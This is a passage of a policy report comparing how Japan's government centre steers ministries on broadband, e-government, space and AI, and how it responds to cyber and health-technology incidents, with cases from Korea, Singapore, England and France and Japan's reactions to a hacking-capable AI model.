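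South Korea had no Japanese-style headquarters in this field, yet in 2001 it had 17.2 broadband subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, compared with Japan's 2.2. In 1994 its president had settled a dispute between three ministries by putting one of them, renamed the Ministry of Information and Communication, in charge of the whole telecoms sector, including the industrial policy the other two had handled. The ministry licensed a competitor, Hanaro, whose cheap DSL forced the former monopoly to respond. A single strong ministry and a new competitor were enough in Korea, though its former monopoly had never had as much political influence as NTT had in Japan.

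The Japanese targets also counted the households that could get a connection, whether or not they wanted one. Tillväxtanalys quotes the government's own summary of the problem: "The highways are in place, but there are no cars using them." In July 2003 only 24.4% of the available DSL lines and 3.2% of the fibre connections were in use.

A new strategy that month therefore set the same targets of 30 million and 10 million for actual use. A year later the headquarters replaced the first target with 40 million subscriptions at 144 kilobits per second or more, wired or wireless, which let it count third-generation mobile phones. Fixed broadband reached 22.4 million subscriptions in 2005, according to Kushida and Oh, so the government would have missed its original target for use. Counting phones was defensible because people used them to go online, but the headquarters made the change when the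 old target already looked out of reach.

### Putting government forms online

The headquarters had more direct influence over online government, because ministries had to do the work themselves. Between March 2001 and March 2004, the share of national procedures that people could complete online rose from 1% to 96%. The ministries would probably not have put nearly all of them online so quickly without a common target.

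Online applications made up only 0.7% of the total in ministries' general-purpose filing systems in fiscal 2003. Applicants often still had to post or deliver supporting documents, and some could not pay the fee online.

The IT Strategic Headquarters issued a programme every year, such as the *e-Japan 2002 Program*, to carry the strategy into each ministry's policies. According to the internal affairs ministry's (総務省) 2005 white paper, the yearly priority plans listed specific measures, the ministries responsible and the target years. However, a ministry could meet a target for availability by putting its existing form on a website, without dropping any rules or required attachments. The headquarters did steer the ministries, but towards a result of little value. The agriculture ministry made much the same mistake two decades later with its 3,300 procedures.

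In 2006 the headquarters switched to a target for use, aiming for 50% of applications to be made online by fiscal 2010. At that point use was still below 1%, according to an industry council for electronic commerce. The internal affairs ministry's 2008 evaluation reports that the government concentrated on 165 procedures, mainly those with at least 100,000 applications a year, and had ministries write action plans for them. The health ministry reported that 7.4% of applications under its 77 procedures came in online in fiscal 2006. It had started dropping required attachments and planned to ask large employers for their cooperation in person. Online use was still far below 50%, but the new target had at least led the ministry to work on the right problem.

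In a draft strategy of June 2009, an expert panel under the headquarters admitted that earlier strategies had tended to put technology first and follow the logic of suppliers, and that many citizens had not felt the benefits. In *Progress and Issues of e-Government Policy of Japan*, Morita (2014) judged that the policy had been revised often but had still failed to improve services as people expected. Takamatsu and colleagues counted seven national strategies between 2001 and 2018, or about one every three years, so a ministry that disliked one strategy could expect another fairly soon.

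In *我が国のIT戦略「世界最先端IT国家創造宣言」について*, 石渡 (2016), an official in the headquarters' secretariat, blames failures before the 2013 strategy partly on duplicated spending by ministries. The 2013 strategy came with something closer to a management tool, a schedule that set out who would do what by when. It also set targets for the government's own computer systems, which were to halve the number of systems from about 1,450 by fiscal 2018 and to cut running costs of about ¥400 billion a year by 30% by fiscal 2021.

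By early 2016 the ministries responsible for carrying out the plan were forecasting that they would cut their systems to 542 and save more than ¥100 billion a year. But the government's chief information officer had held over 380 hearings and reviews on large systems, which provided at least some check on each ministry's part of the plan.

### The space headquarters

Space policy is a harder test than broadband because a ministry stood to lose authority. Until 2008 the science ministry dominated the field. It supervised most of the work of the space agency, JAXA, and its advisory commission guided the programme. The Diet had also resolved in 1969 that Japan would use space only for peaceful purposes, which governments took to rule out most military use.

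Japan's Basic Space Act of 2008 created a headquarters under the prime minister and allowed the use of space for national security. In 2012 the Diet loosened JAXA's own restriction on national security work, abolished the science ministry's commission and gave the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry a share in supervising the agency. The 2015 basic plan put security first among its goals, and in January 2017 the defence ministry launched its own communications satellite.

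The headquarters deserves only part of the credit for this. Members of parliament from the governing and opposition parties sponsored the act that set it up, and the Diet lifted the restrictions. The government had also decided to build reconnaissance satellites in 1998, after a North Korean missile flew over Japan. The headquarters is better understood as one result of a political shift already under way, which it helped turn into projects.

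Budgets took much longer to change. The first basic plan, in 2009, called for 34 satellites in five years and estimated the cost at up to ¥2.5 trillion in public and private money, or ¥500 billion a year. The government was then spending roughly ¥350 billion a year on space, and this fell towards ¥300 billion in the early 2010s. Japan launched far fewer satellites than planned. The plan had combined what ministries and researchers wanted but did not specify who would pay.

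The best evidence of steering is a single project, a set of satellites that makes satellite positioning more accurate over Japan. Four ministries had shared the research, and the companies that were supposed to build a business on it had pulled out. The first satellite went up in 2010, but no ministry wanted to pay for the rest. In September 2011 the cabinet gave the project to the Cabinet Office, which started a four-satellite service in November 2018. The project missed a later target of seven working satellites by fiscal 2023. Still, the centre found it money and an owner, by taking over the work itself.

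Space spending rose steeply, passing ¥600 billion in fiscal 2023 including supplementary budgets, and in 2024 JAXA began running a fund worth ¥1 trillion over ten years. The plan probably explains only a small part of this increase, which came some fifteen years after the first plan, when defence spending was rising fast and private companies had changed the launch business. Since 2015, though, the plan has included a year-by-year schedule for each project, which the headquarters revises every year, so anyone can check whether a satellite is late.

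### Ten initiatives in the Second AI Basic Plan

The government's AI plan has no such schedule. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated July, contains 80 numbered initiatives, two of which are repeats. For most of them, it lists several responsible bodies and marks one as the lead. Ten are under the heading "Realizing responsible agile governance", the part that deals most directly with AI's dangers.

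| Initiative, shortened | Lead body | Others named | Deadline, target figure or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Study risks faster and keep reviewing the rules, including the AI Promotion Act | Cabinet Office | Relevant ministries | None |
| 2. Write rules and guidelines, including for AI agents in government | Cabinet Office | Three, plus relevant ministries | None |
| 3. Gather information on AI at the headquarters and encourage ministries to review their rules | Cabinet Office | Relevant ministries | None |
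| 4. Respond to cyberattacks, fraud and terrorism that use AI | National Police Agency | Two | None |
| 5. Check critical systems for weaknesses, using frontier models, and alert their operators | Cabinet Secretariat | Eleven | None |
| 6. Keep strengthening cyber defence with frontier models | Cabinet Secretariat | Relevant ministries | None |
| 7. Build up the technical evaluation of AI models | Cabinet Office | Two, plus relevant ministries | None |
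| 8. Support technology for detecting AI-generated content | Internal affairs ministry | Two | None |
| 9. Take measures so that young people can use AI safely | Children and Families Agency | Six | None |
| 10. Expand advice for people whom AI has harmed | Cabinet Office | One, plus relevant ministries | None |

The Cabinet Office leads five of the ten initiatives and the Cabinet Secretariat leads two, so the centre has given most of the work to itself. This avoids disputes over who leads, and a central lead can bring the other bodies together. But those seven initiatives depend on organisations with almost no field offices, and the headquarters has to check the progress of the Cabinet Office, where its own staff work.

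The plan specifies little about what any one ministry must do, even in its fifth initiative, the most concrete of the ten. That initiative includes checks of government systems, alerts to operators and early work in finance that other sectors are to copy. The health ministry is one of the twelve bodies responsible for it, but the plan does not specify whether the ministry must check hospitals, how many, or by when, so the prime minister has no specific commitment to enforce.

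The third initiative is meant to bring reports of incidents, foreign developments and test results together at the headquarters, which ought to help. But the plan then only encourages ministries to inspect their own rules "voluntarily", so a ministry that received a warning and did nothing would still be complying with it.

There are reasons to leave money and dates out of the plan. Japanese ministries decide spending through the annual budget, so a plan that fixed sums in July would pre-empt the finance ministry. Exact targets for AI can also become outdated within months. But the government could have set a date for finishing the first round of system checks without knowing what AI models will be like in 2027.

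### What changed after December 2025, and who checks

The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which the cabinet adopted on 23 December, had 63 initiatives, one of them a repeat. The government had intended to revise the plan about once a year but rewrote it after less than seven months, which shows the system can react quickly when AI changes. The changes were mainly additions. The governance heading grew from six initiatives to ten, with new ones on sharing information, defending systems with frontier models, young people and advice for those harmed.

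Some changes gave the Cabinet Office the lead on existing work. In December the economy ministry led the work on who is liable when AI causes damage, and in July the Cabinet Office took over. The internal affairs ministry, which had sole responsibility for using AI to secure communications, now shares a broader version of that task under the Cabinet Office's lead. These transfers look like steering, but the economy ministry may have been glad to pass on a difficult legal question. The plans do not record who asked for the changes.

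However, the December plan promised to double the staff of Japan's AI safety institute, while the July plan promises only to expand it.

The second plan's July timing may matter more than any of its new wording, because ministries file their budget requests in August and could cite the plan when asking for money. The first plan appeared when the cabinet was about to settle the budget, too late to shape the requests. The fiscal 2027 budget will therefore be the first fair test of whether the AI plan influences spending.

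Both plans describe follow-up in almost identical words. The headquarters tracks implementation and sets and monitors "appropriate benchmarks", with help from a council of ministry officials and an expert panel. Neither plan lists the benchmarks. The July plan adds that the government will make the state of each effort visible so that it can spot problems early. That would be a real improvement if it meant a public table of measures, dates and results, like the one for space. Internal progress reports would be much weaker, because ministries would be judging their own work against goals as loose as "strengthen" and "promote".

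### Short lists in South Korea, and reviews in Britain and France

South Korea took the opposite approach at almost the same time as e-Japan. In January 2001 President Kim Dae-jung set up a Special Committee for e-Government, chaired by a professor, which brought together vice-ministers and outside experts. It aimed to finish 11 projects by the end of 2002, shortly before Kim's term ended. The projects included a single website for government purchasing, online tax filing, a portal for official documents and links between the four social insurance systems.

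Each project needed ministries to share data or give up separate systems. A vice-minister who fell behind had to explain the delay to colleagues and ultimately to the president. Most of the systems opened on time. The purchasing website is still the usual example, because it replaced separate procedures across the public sector with one.

The committee had several advantages that are hard to copy. Ministries had already begun some of the projects, so it could choose ones that were nearly ready. A law from 1995 and a fund from 1996 also gave Korea's information ministry legal and financial tools for this kind of work, as Kushida and Oh describe. But the deadline had drawbacks, since a body in a hurry can easily treat privacy as just another objection to overcome. A national database of school records set off a long dispute with the teachers' union, and in 2003 the national human rights commission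 advised the government to remove sensitive parts of it.

Still, the committee seems to have steered more than Korea's later presidential committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Both had access to a president, but senior ministry officials took part in the earlier committee, and its list was short enough to check item by item.

The UK's National Science and Technology Council did not publish its choices, so outsiders could learn little about its priorities. Boris Johnson created it in June 2021 as a cabinet committee, chaired by the prime minister, to decide which technologies mattered most. In August 2022 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee reviewed the government's plans in *"Science and technology superpower": more than a slogan?* and complained of many separate strategies with little follow-through and unclear responsibilities among the bodies involved. Liz Truss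 dropped the council a month later, and Rishi Sunak brought it back that autumn.

In March 2023 the government named five critical technologies, including AI. The list is short enough to count as setting priorities, but cabinet committees meet in secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any department gave anything up to make room for these technologies.

President Emmanuel Macron launched France's national AI strategy in March 2018 with about €1.5 billion in funding up to 2022. The Cour des comptes, the state's audit court, has since examined the strategy twice. In November 2025, the court credited it with strengthening research and start-ups, but found that the government had done too little to spread AI to ordinary companies and public offices. The court also wanted stronger coordination close to the prime minister. Results were better where the strategy paid for specific things, such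 as research institutes and professorships, than where it depended on many ministries changing how they worked.

French auditors could reach such conclusions partly because they had budget lines and promised results to compare. An auditor would have trouble saying that any of the ten Japanese initiatives had failed.

### The case for broad plans

Officials can reasonably defend broad plans as a way to win ministries' support. A ministry whose programmes appear in a plan has a reason to back it, and may then accept another ministry's programme that it would otherwise have fought. A headquarters that cannot give orders needs this goodwill. If a plan names only five priorities, the ministries left out may conclude that their work doesn't matter and stop coming to meetings. That could be harmful on a subject like AI, which involves nearly every ministry, because a ministry left out this year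 may have to handle an emergency next year.

A broad plan also shows who is responsible. Marking one lead body for each item directly addresses the confusion over leads that the Cabinet Office described in its 2014 review. A member of the Diet asking about protecting young people from AI can now see that the Children and Families Agency has to answer. The remedy is incomplete because six of the ten governance initiatives include "relevant ministries and agencies" without naming them all, so any ministry left unnamed can decide that it isn't relevant.

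Broad consent is more useful for promoting AI, which is what most of the plan does, than for defending hospitals. A government could serve both aims by keeping all 80 initiatives and picking five or six for the prime minister to follow. Each of these would have a single responsible minister, a deadline and a result that an outsider can check. For example, the health minister might report by the end of March how many hospitals had fixed the weaknesses the government warned them about.

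## Responding to cyber and health-technology incidents

Even if the health minister reported on time, some hospitals might not fix their security weaknesses before attackers broke in. The government would then have only hours or days to respond, too little time to revise a plan or settle a budget.

### Six steps

Responding to an incident takes six steps, some of which overlap:

1. **Detection.** Someone notices that a system is behaving wrongly. This takes constant monitoring, or staff who follow up users' complaints.
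2. **Reporting.** Those who noticed tell the people who can act, including any other organisation at risk.
3. **Deciding who leads.** One person or organisation takes charge and settles conflicts, such as whether to shut down a service that people need.
4. **Technical action.** Engineers disconnect computers, block the attackers' addresses or correct the software.
5. **Public communication.** Officials explain what happened and what people should do.
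6. **Learning.** Investigators find out what went wrong, and someone checks that the organisation has fixed it.

A council of ministers can help with leadership, by agreeing in advance who takes charge, and with learning, by pressing ministries to change afterwards. It can do very little about the other parts of incident response. The AI Strategic Headquarters held five meetings in its first ten months, about one every 75 days, so an incident lasting 15 days would coincide with a regular meeting only about one time in five. The prime minister can call an emergency meeting, but only after someone has detected and reported the problem, and ministers lack the technical knowledge to decide, for example, which server to disconnect.

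Those steps need an operating unit, meaning a standing team with technical staff on duty, access to the data, and permission to act without waiting for a meeting.

### The pension data breach of 2015

Japan's Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the chief cabinet secretary, began work in January 2015. The Cabinet Secretariat's cybersecurity centre, NISC, which monitored ministries' internet traffic, gave it something close to an operating unit. Four months later, attackers stole about 1.25 million records from the Japan Pension Service, a public corporation that administers pensions under the health ministry.

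Sudō (須藤, 2016) reconstructed the attack in *日本年金機構の個人情報流出事件の詳細と教訓* from the inquiries, interviews and internal documents. At 10:28 on 8 May an office in Fukuoka received an email that appeared to be about pension reform. An employee clicked its link 21 minutes later, and a virus began contacting outside servers. NISC noticed the traffic and raised the alarm, and at 15:25 the Service unplugged the computer. The attackers had already taken the email addresses of 225 employees, but nobody examined the computer closely enough to discover this. A week later a security company advised that the virus was not of a type that leaked information, and the Service closed the matter.

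On 18 May the attackers sent 99 emails addressed to employees by name. Two days later an employee at the Tokyo headquarters opened an infected attachment, and within about half an hour the attackers had an administrator's password that worked on every computer they went on to infect. They copied the records to a server they had hijacked at a Tokyo shipping company. On 22 May NISC again noticed suspicious traffic from Fukuoka, and that office went offline, but the theft from Tokyo continued until a contractor spotted it after one o'clock the next morning. On 28 May the police found the data, and the Service learned what it had lost.

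The Japan Pension Service told the public about the theft on 1 June. It said that most of the stolen records contained a pension number, a name and a date of birth, and that about 52,000 also contained an address (日本年金機構, 2015).

The centre had twice detected part of the attack fairly quickly, but the reporting that should have followed broke down. In *情報セキュリティ強化等に向けた組織・業務改革*, the health ministry (厚生労働省, 2015) admitted that its own chief information security officer heard nothing about the attack on the Service until 28 May. Senior officials of the ministry and the Service did not share information until 25 May, 17 days after the first alert. Some officials had seen themselves only as a contact point or assumed that another section had reported. The ministry's security team, which received NISC's alerts, effectively had one person for the job, who also had other work.

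The ministry had also failed to make full use of an earlier warning. On 22 April similar emails had infected its own computers, and NISC alerted it. The ministry blocked one of the attackers' addresses but not the whole domain, and it did not tell the Service. Its independent inquiry concluded that blocking the domain would have prevented the virus's communications on 8 May. NISC had warned of both attacks, but the Service, which held the pension records, never learned that they were connected.

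NISC could require very little of the Service. Its alerts went to the ministry, which had to pass them through its pensions bureau to the Service. The government's common security standards did not apply to the Service because it was a public corporation, not a ministry.

The headquarters did more after the breach. It published its own inquiry on 20 August, and on 11 September the chief cabinet secretary, as its head, sent the health minister a formal recommendation. It is hard to find a documented case of the digital minister using such a power. The recommendation probably did not change the health ministry's plans much, because the ministry published its reforms only a week later and its own inquiry had demanded many of the same things. But it did make the ministry account for its reforms, and the health minister was still reporting progress to the headquarters some 19 months later (厚生労働省,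 2017).

The ministry moved responsibility for security to a more senior official and planned a dedicated office with a full-time outside expert. The Service took its internal network off the internet and set up an incident team. In 2016 the Diet extended NISC's monitoring and audits to the Service and similar corporations, which closed the most obvious gap in oversight. The Diet had also postponed the Service's use of the national identification number. The Service (日本年金機構, 2016) described checks by NISC and the privacy regulator that took place before it judged itself ready to use the number, so it had a practical reason to satisfy both bodies.

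The Board of Audit (会計検査院, 2016) showed that habits changed slowly after the breach. On visits between December 2015 and June 2016, its inspectors found pension data stored against the rules on the hard disks of office computers at eight sites. At one Osaka office, 2,464 records had been there since before the breach. The Service then told the auditors that it had deleted all such data nationwide, but the auditors found more in October and November. Their figures for the direct costs of the breach add up to about ¥1.18 billion, mostly for new pension numbers, letters and a call centre.

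### The faults in the contact-tracing app

The health ministry launched COCOA, a contact-tracing app, in June 2020. The app stopped working on many phones, though nobody had attacked it, and the ministry took four months to find out.

The centre was closely involved at the start. デジタル庁's *新型コロナウイルス接触確認アプリ（COCOA）の取組に関する総括報告書 参考資料集* (2023) lists four meetings of a government "Tech Team" and three of an expert panel. Kusunoki (楠, 2021), a panel member, recalls in *接触確認アプリ COCOA からの教訓* joining volunteers' discussions about such an app in April 2020 and later advising the Cabinet Secretariat on it. But the health ministry took charge because only public health centres could reliably confirm who had tested positive, and Apple and Google restricted the necessary phone software to public health authorities.

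The app scored each contact by its length, recency and radio signal strength. It multiplied the scores and alerted the user if the result was high enough. An update on 28 September was meant to stop the many unnecessary alerts that had been creating work for the health centres. After the update, the app did not work properly with Google's software and the result on Android phones was always too low to trigger an alert, according to 厚生労働省's *Android版の接触確認アプリの不具合について*. Android users therefore got no alerts even after close contact with an infected person.

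The ministry released the update without testing the whole process from a positive test to an alert. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *接触確認アプリ「COCOA」の不具合の発生経緯の調査と再発防止の検討について（概要）* (2021) describes this as unavoidable to some extent, since the health centres needed relief and no suitable test environment existed. The inquiry was the ministry's own, so some leniency is to be expected. The test environment was ready on 12 October, but the test still did not take place. The inquiry thought the test might have had higher priority if the ministry had understood the risk as well as its contractor and the government CIO's advisers did.

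The centre's specialists therefore seem to have known that an untested update was risky, but not that this one had failed. They could advise the ministry, but the app and the contract were the ministry's.

A member of the public found the fault and posted a warning on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, on 25 November 2020, according to the full report of the inquiry. The warning was on a list of points to consider by 4 December, but nobody examined it. In January newspapers reported that users were not getting alerts, and the contractor finally tested the app on real phones. It told the ministry about the fault on 1 February 2021, 126 days after the update and 68 days after the warning. The ministry told the public two days later and released a correction on 18 February, 17 days after hearing from the contractor.

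*Suga apologizes for glitch in Japan's COVID-19 contact-tracing app* (The Jakarta Post, 2021) reports that about a third of the nearly 25 million people who had downloaded the app got no alerts. *Japan's COVID-19 app failed to pass on some contact warnings* (Reuters) gives the figure as 30% of Android users, citing the broadcaster NHK. The first figure fits better with the ministry's description of a fault in the Android version as a whole. The ministry did not say whether the fault had helped the virus to spread.

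Afterwards the Cabinet Secretariat's IT office and the ministry formed a joint team to run the app. This was probably the most useful change, because it involved the Secretariat's engineers in the work. The Board of Audit also demanded improvements from the health minister in October 2021. By September 2022 people had downloaded the app about 40.7 million times and registered 3.6 million positive tests (厚生労働省, *全数届出見直しに伴うCOCOAの今後の取扱について*, 2022). Alerts ended that November because the government had stopped requiring doctors to report every case. The Digital Agency (2023) then published a review, based on interviews and user surveys, for use in the next pandemic.

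### The intrusion at the cybersecurity centre

On 4 August 2023 NISC disclosed that someone had probably stolen emails from its own system. According to its public notice, the suspicious traffic occurred between early October 2022 and mid-June 2023. NISC first found traces of it on 13 June, 52 days before the disclosure. It shut down the email system over the next two days to investigate, and replaced the equipment it suspected. On 21 June it found evidence that the intruders had exploited a flaw that the equipment's maker had not known about. NISC also contacted people whose messages the intruders might have taken. The Japan Meteorological Agency announced a similar leak on 4 August.

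NISC controlled the system, so it needed nobody's permission to respond, and it acted within a day or two of finding the traces. By then the intrusion had gone unnoticed for about eight months, and legal authority over ministries would not have helped NISC detect it sooner. An unknown flaw is hard for any organisation to detect, so the length of the intrusion is not good evidence of carelessness.

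The case shows a weakness in having one centre for everything. NISC's staff used email to deal with ministries, companies and foreign governments, so an intruder could have read about other organisations' weaknesses. NISC was also the victim as well as the body that would normally examine a serious incident in government. The pension breach had led to three inquiries, one under a former Supreme Court judge. No public account of this intrusion is as detailed, and it is difficult to say what NISC changed beyond the equipment.

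### The 2025 cyber defence laws

The intrusion did not cause the later reform, although it may have made the reform easier to argue for. The government had already promised to reorganise NISC and introduce "active cyber defence", meaning action against attackers before they do serious damage, in its National Security Strategy of December 2022, by which time the intruders were in NISC's email.

The Diet passed two cybersecurity laws in May 2025. On 1 July the prime minister took over from the chief cabinet secretary as chair of the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, and every minister became a member. NISC became the National Cybersecurity Office, led by a new official with the rank of administrative vice-minister, the highest in the civil service. The rank matters because Japanese bureau chiefs are much more likely to take instructions from someone senior.

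The laws also give more people the power to carry out particular steps:

- For detection, the government can collect and analyse certain data about internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders, under the supervision of an independent commission.
- For reporting, operators of essential services must report attacks on important systems to the minister responsible for their industry and to the prime minister.
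- For technical action, the police and the Self-Defense Forces can enter and disable computers that attackers are using, normally with the commission's approval in advance.

The reporting duty provides something close to what was missing in 2015, because reports now go to the centre and the ministry at the same time instead of passing through one to reach the other. But it covers only industries listed in an economic security law. When the Diet passed the cyber laws, that list had 15 industries, from electricity to credit cards, and did not include hospitals. A hospital could therefore suffer the kind of attack that most worries people about AI without having to report it under this duty.

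Most of the new powers take effect in stages up to 2027, so no incident has yet tested them properly. As written, they go well beyond coordination, since the police and the armed forces can act against an attacker even if a ministry is slow to respond. They do not let the National Cybersecurity Office run a ministry's systems, and they would not have required the health ministry to test its app.

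### Singapore's SingHealth breach and England's WannaCry outbreak

In 2018 attackers copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics. They also took the medication records of about 160,000 of these patients, including Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong. Singapore already had a Cyber Security Agency in the prime minister's office, so the case is a good comparison with NISC.

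A Committee of Inquiry published an account in January 2019. The attackers had been in the network since August 2017. Staff at the company that ran the hospitals' computers noticed suspicious attempts to log in to the patient database from 11 June 2018. The copying began on 27 June, and on 4 July a database administrator noticed the strange queries and stopped them. The company did not tell the Cyber Security Agency until 10 July, and the government told the public on 20 July.

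The manager responsible for security incidents had put off reporting, partly for fear of pressure and more demands for updates. The committee thought that faster action in June could have stopped the theft. As with the Pension Service, technical staff had become suspicious, but the people who should have passed this on held back, so the agency under the prime minister could not help. A law that Parliament had passed before the theft, but that took effect afterwards, has since required operators of essential systems to report incidents and allowed the agency's head to direct them to act.

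The WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 did its damage much faster. The malicious program locked computers, demanded payment and disrupted about a third of the 236 hospital and other health service trusts in England. The National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) estimated that trusts cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. NHS England, the body then running the health service, declared a major incident at 4 pm on the first day. That evening a security researcher found a way to stop the program spreading, so the worst was over before much of the official response was under way.

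The auditors found that the health department had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it with local organisations. It was not clear at first who should lead. Some hospitals called the police and others called different national bodies, and many couldn't use email because they had shut it down or the attack had disabled it.

The centre knew about the weakness before the attack. NHS Digital, the health service's national IT body, had sent alerts in March and April telling hospitals to install the software patch that would have protected them. It had also inspected the security of 88 trusts, none of which passed, but it had no power to make them improve. The warnings failed because nobody could enforce them or check in time whether hospitals had acted.

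In Singapore and Japan, news of the attacks was slow to reach the people who could have helped. In England everyone knew at once, and the weak points were prevention and leadership. An office under the head of government can reasonably be expected to improve leadership, but it will improve reporting only if the people closest to the computers are required to call it and have no reason to fear doing so.

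### What centralising decisions gains and costs

Japan's prime minister's office has more experience with earthquakes than with cyberattacks. Chijiwa's *The crisis management system in the Kantei* compares several disasters, which comes close to a before-and-after test of what central coordinating bodies can do.

When an earthquake struck Kobe in January 1995, the agency responsible for disasters had nobody on night duty. A security guard noticed a fax and telephoned an official at home 20 minutes after the earthquake. The government took three days to set up an emergency headquarters. Afterwards it created a crisis centre under the prime minister's office, a team of bureau chiefs who assemble in an emergency, and a senior crisis management post with authority to make the first decisions.

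The first major shock near Kumamoto came at 21:26 on 14 April 2016. The prime minister's office had a response room running by 21:31 and a disaster headquarters by 22:10. Officials sent food and other supplies without waiting for requests, and a group of directors and section chiefs met almost daily for about a month to sort out problems. This is one of the clearest cases in Japan of a central body improving the response to an incident. The gap between 44 minutes here and three days in the other earthquake is too large to put down to luck, although the earthquakes differed in scale and a faster central response does not by itself show that help reached people sooner.

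Rank was part of the reason. A former head of nuclear emergency planning in the Cabinet Office told Chijiwa that bureau chiefs from other ministries would not cooperate on the planning head's word alone, and that having the crisis manager in the room helped.

Centralising also causes problems, which were worst in the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Prime Minister Kan and his close advisers worked on the fifth floor, while the crisis team worked in the basement, where staff could not use mobile phones. Each group drew up its own evacuation plan, and the politicians arranged power-supply trucks that the crisis team was already arranging. Kan also took more than two hours to declare a nuclear emergency, because neither he nor the officials around him understood that other measures depended on the declaration. The official inquiry concluded that his direct intervention did more harm than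 good.

The Diet responded in 2012 with an unusual limit on the prime minister, who can still issue directions in a nuclear disaster, but not on technical safety questions that belong to the nuclear regulator. A similar limit would make sense for AI, where a prime minister may have to decide whether to warn the public but is badly placed to judge what a model can do. Chijiwa suggests giving the prime minister's office scientific advisers for crises in fields including AI.

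Decisions at the top can also bypass the people who have to carry them out. On 27 February 2020, Prime Minister Abe asked all schools to close. He had not consulted the education ministry first. Work also piles up at the centre, especially for the chief cabinet secretary, who coordinates the response and gives the press conferences. The office responsible for the first response relies on officials on loan, and its performance suffered when the Kumamoto earthquakes struck just after the April staff rotation. New staff now get a manual before they start and training on arrival.

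Chijiwa relies heavily on interviews with people who ran this system, and they naturally think it has improved. They also acknowledged remaining difficulties, and one former crisis manager listed a large cyberattack among the emergencies that would be hard to handle despite all the preparation.

A cyber or AI incident is harder to manage centrally than an earthquake, partly because it can go unnoticed. COCOA failed for four months before the ministry knew. The people who can stop a faulty AI system may also work for a company abroad, whereas the centre knows which organisations have rescue helicopters. The Kumamoto practice that transfers best is probably the daily meeting of officials senior enough to commit their ministries, but technical decisions should stay with the people who understand the system.

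### The planned gathering of AI incident information

Under the second AI basic plan from Japan's Cabinet Office, the AI Strategic Headquarters is to collect reports of AI incidents and encourage ministries to review their rules. Other parts of the plan cover the remaining steps, as the table shows.

| Step | Who has a role under the plan | What the plan leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | AI safety institute, through model tests and foreign incident reports; Cabinet Secretariat, through checks of government systems | Failures that only a company or a user can see |
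| Reporting | Ministries, companies and others, to the headquarters | Who must report, what and how soon |
| Deciding who leads | National Police Agency for crime and terrorism; Cabinet Secretariat for cyber defence | Incidents that fit both or neither |
| Technical action | Ministries, operators of essential services and software makers | Who can have an AI system switched off |
| Public communication | Cabinet Secretariat, for alerts to operators under Project YATA-Shield, the government's cybersecurity package | Who explains an incident to the public |
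| Learning | The headquarters, by encouraging reviews | Who checks that ministries have acted |

The headquarters is therefore responsible for most of the last step and the receiving end of the second, which is a sensible job for a body of ministers with a small staff. Several ministries may each see one odd failure of an AI agent and think little of it, while someone who reads all the reports could notice that the same model was involved. The plan also makes the safety institute the centre of "information sharing in times of crisis" and calls for a mechanism to connect its test results to ministries' rules and operations. If that mechanism works quickly, it would do what nobody did for the Pension Service in April 2015.

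Collecting reports at the centre was not enough in 2015. Warnings also have to reach whoever runs the threatened system, and that person has to understand how to act on them. The plan describes information flowing to the headquarters, then slowly back out through reviews of rules and guidelines. This would help the government write better guidance for hospitals after an attack, but it would do less for the next hospital targeted, which would depend on alerts from the Cabinet Secretariat.

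Incidents may also go unreported. Japan's basic law on cybersecurity requires ministries to give the cybersecurity headquarters relevant information in good time, but the AI Promotion Act only lets the AI headquarters ask for it. People who have just had an embarrassing failure are the least likely to volunteer it, as the inquiries in Japan and Singapore found. This applies to government testers too, because an incident can start in one of their own tests, as happened at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. A duty to report within a fixed time would help, preferably with some protection for people who report promptly, because a duty alone can lead an organisation to decide that nothing reportable has happened.

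The most serious gap is in deciding who leads. Suppose an AI agent that many hospitals use to manage prescriptions starts making dangerous mistakes, and nobody can tell at first whether the cause is an attack, a faulty update or the model itself. The police would lead on a crime and the Cabinet Secretariat on a cyberattack, while the health ministry would be responsible for the patients. The safety institute might be the only public body able to examine the model. The chief cabinet secretary could put one of these bodies in charge within an hour, but would first have to hear about the problem. In 2017, much went wrong in English hospitals while it was still being settled who was in charge. The government could decide in advance that the health ministry leads until the cause is known, and rehearse this arrangement with a few hospitals.

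## How fast governments reacted to Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 governments got unplanned practice at reacting to a new technology. On 7 April the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. Sakamoto (坂本, 2026) writes in *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる*, a review for the Daiwa Institute of Research, that Anthropic shared it with only about 50 organisations, which were to look for flaws and work out defences in a programme called Project Glasswing.

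Many governments therefore faced the same problem from the same day, so their speed is unusually easy to compare. They had little time to react. About a month later, Anthropic's rival OpenAI had a model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that British government testers judged to be about as capable, though it too went only to selected users. Sakamoto also cites an article in which Anthropic's chief executive said defenders had about six months, a period that ended in early November if counted from early May.

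### Japan's timeline

| Date in 2026 | Days since 7 April | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | 17 | Financial Services Agency | Meets the central bank, the largest banks and the stock exchange |
| 1 May | 24 | Economy ministry | Reports that its minister has met infrastructure operators |
| 12 May | 35 | Prime minister | Tells ministers to act as soon as possible |
| 18 May | 41 | National Cybersecurity Office, with ministries | Adopts Project YATA-Shield and issues alerts |
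| 21 May | 44 | Internal affairs ministry | Meets telecoms companies, broadcasters and local governments |
| 28 May | 51 | Transport ministry | Passes the package on to its operators |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic | Extends access to Japan's government and some financial firms |
| 19 June | 73 | Cabinet Office | Issues a draft revision of the AI basic plan |
| 10 July | 94 | AI Strategic Headquarters | Approves the draft plan |
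| 28 October | 204 | Working group on the AI Promotion Act | Holds its first session |
| 11 November | 218 | Working group | Hears six companies and discusses a first proposal |
| 18 November | 225 | Working group | Circulates a fuller outline |
| 27 November | 234 | Working group | Receives the outline of a bill |

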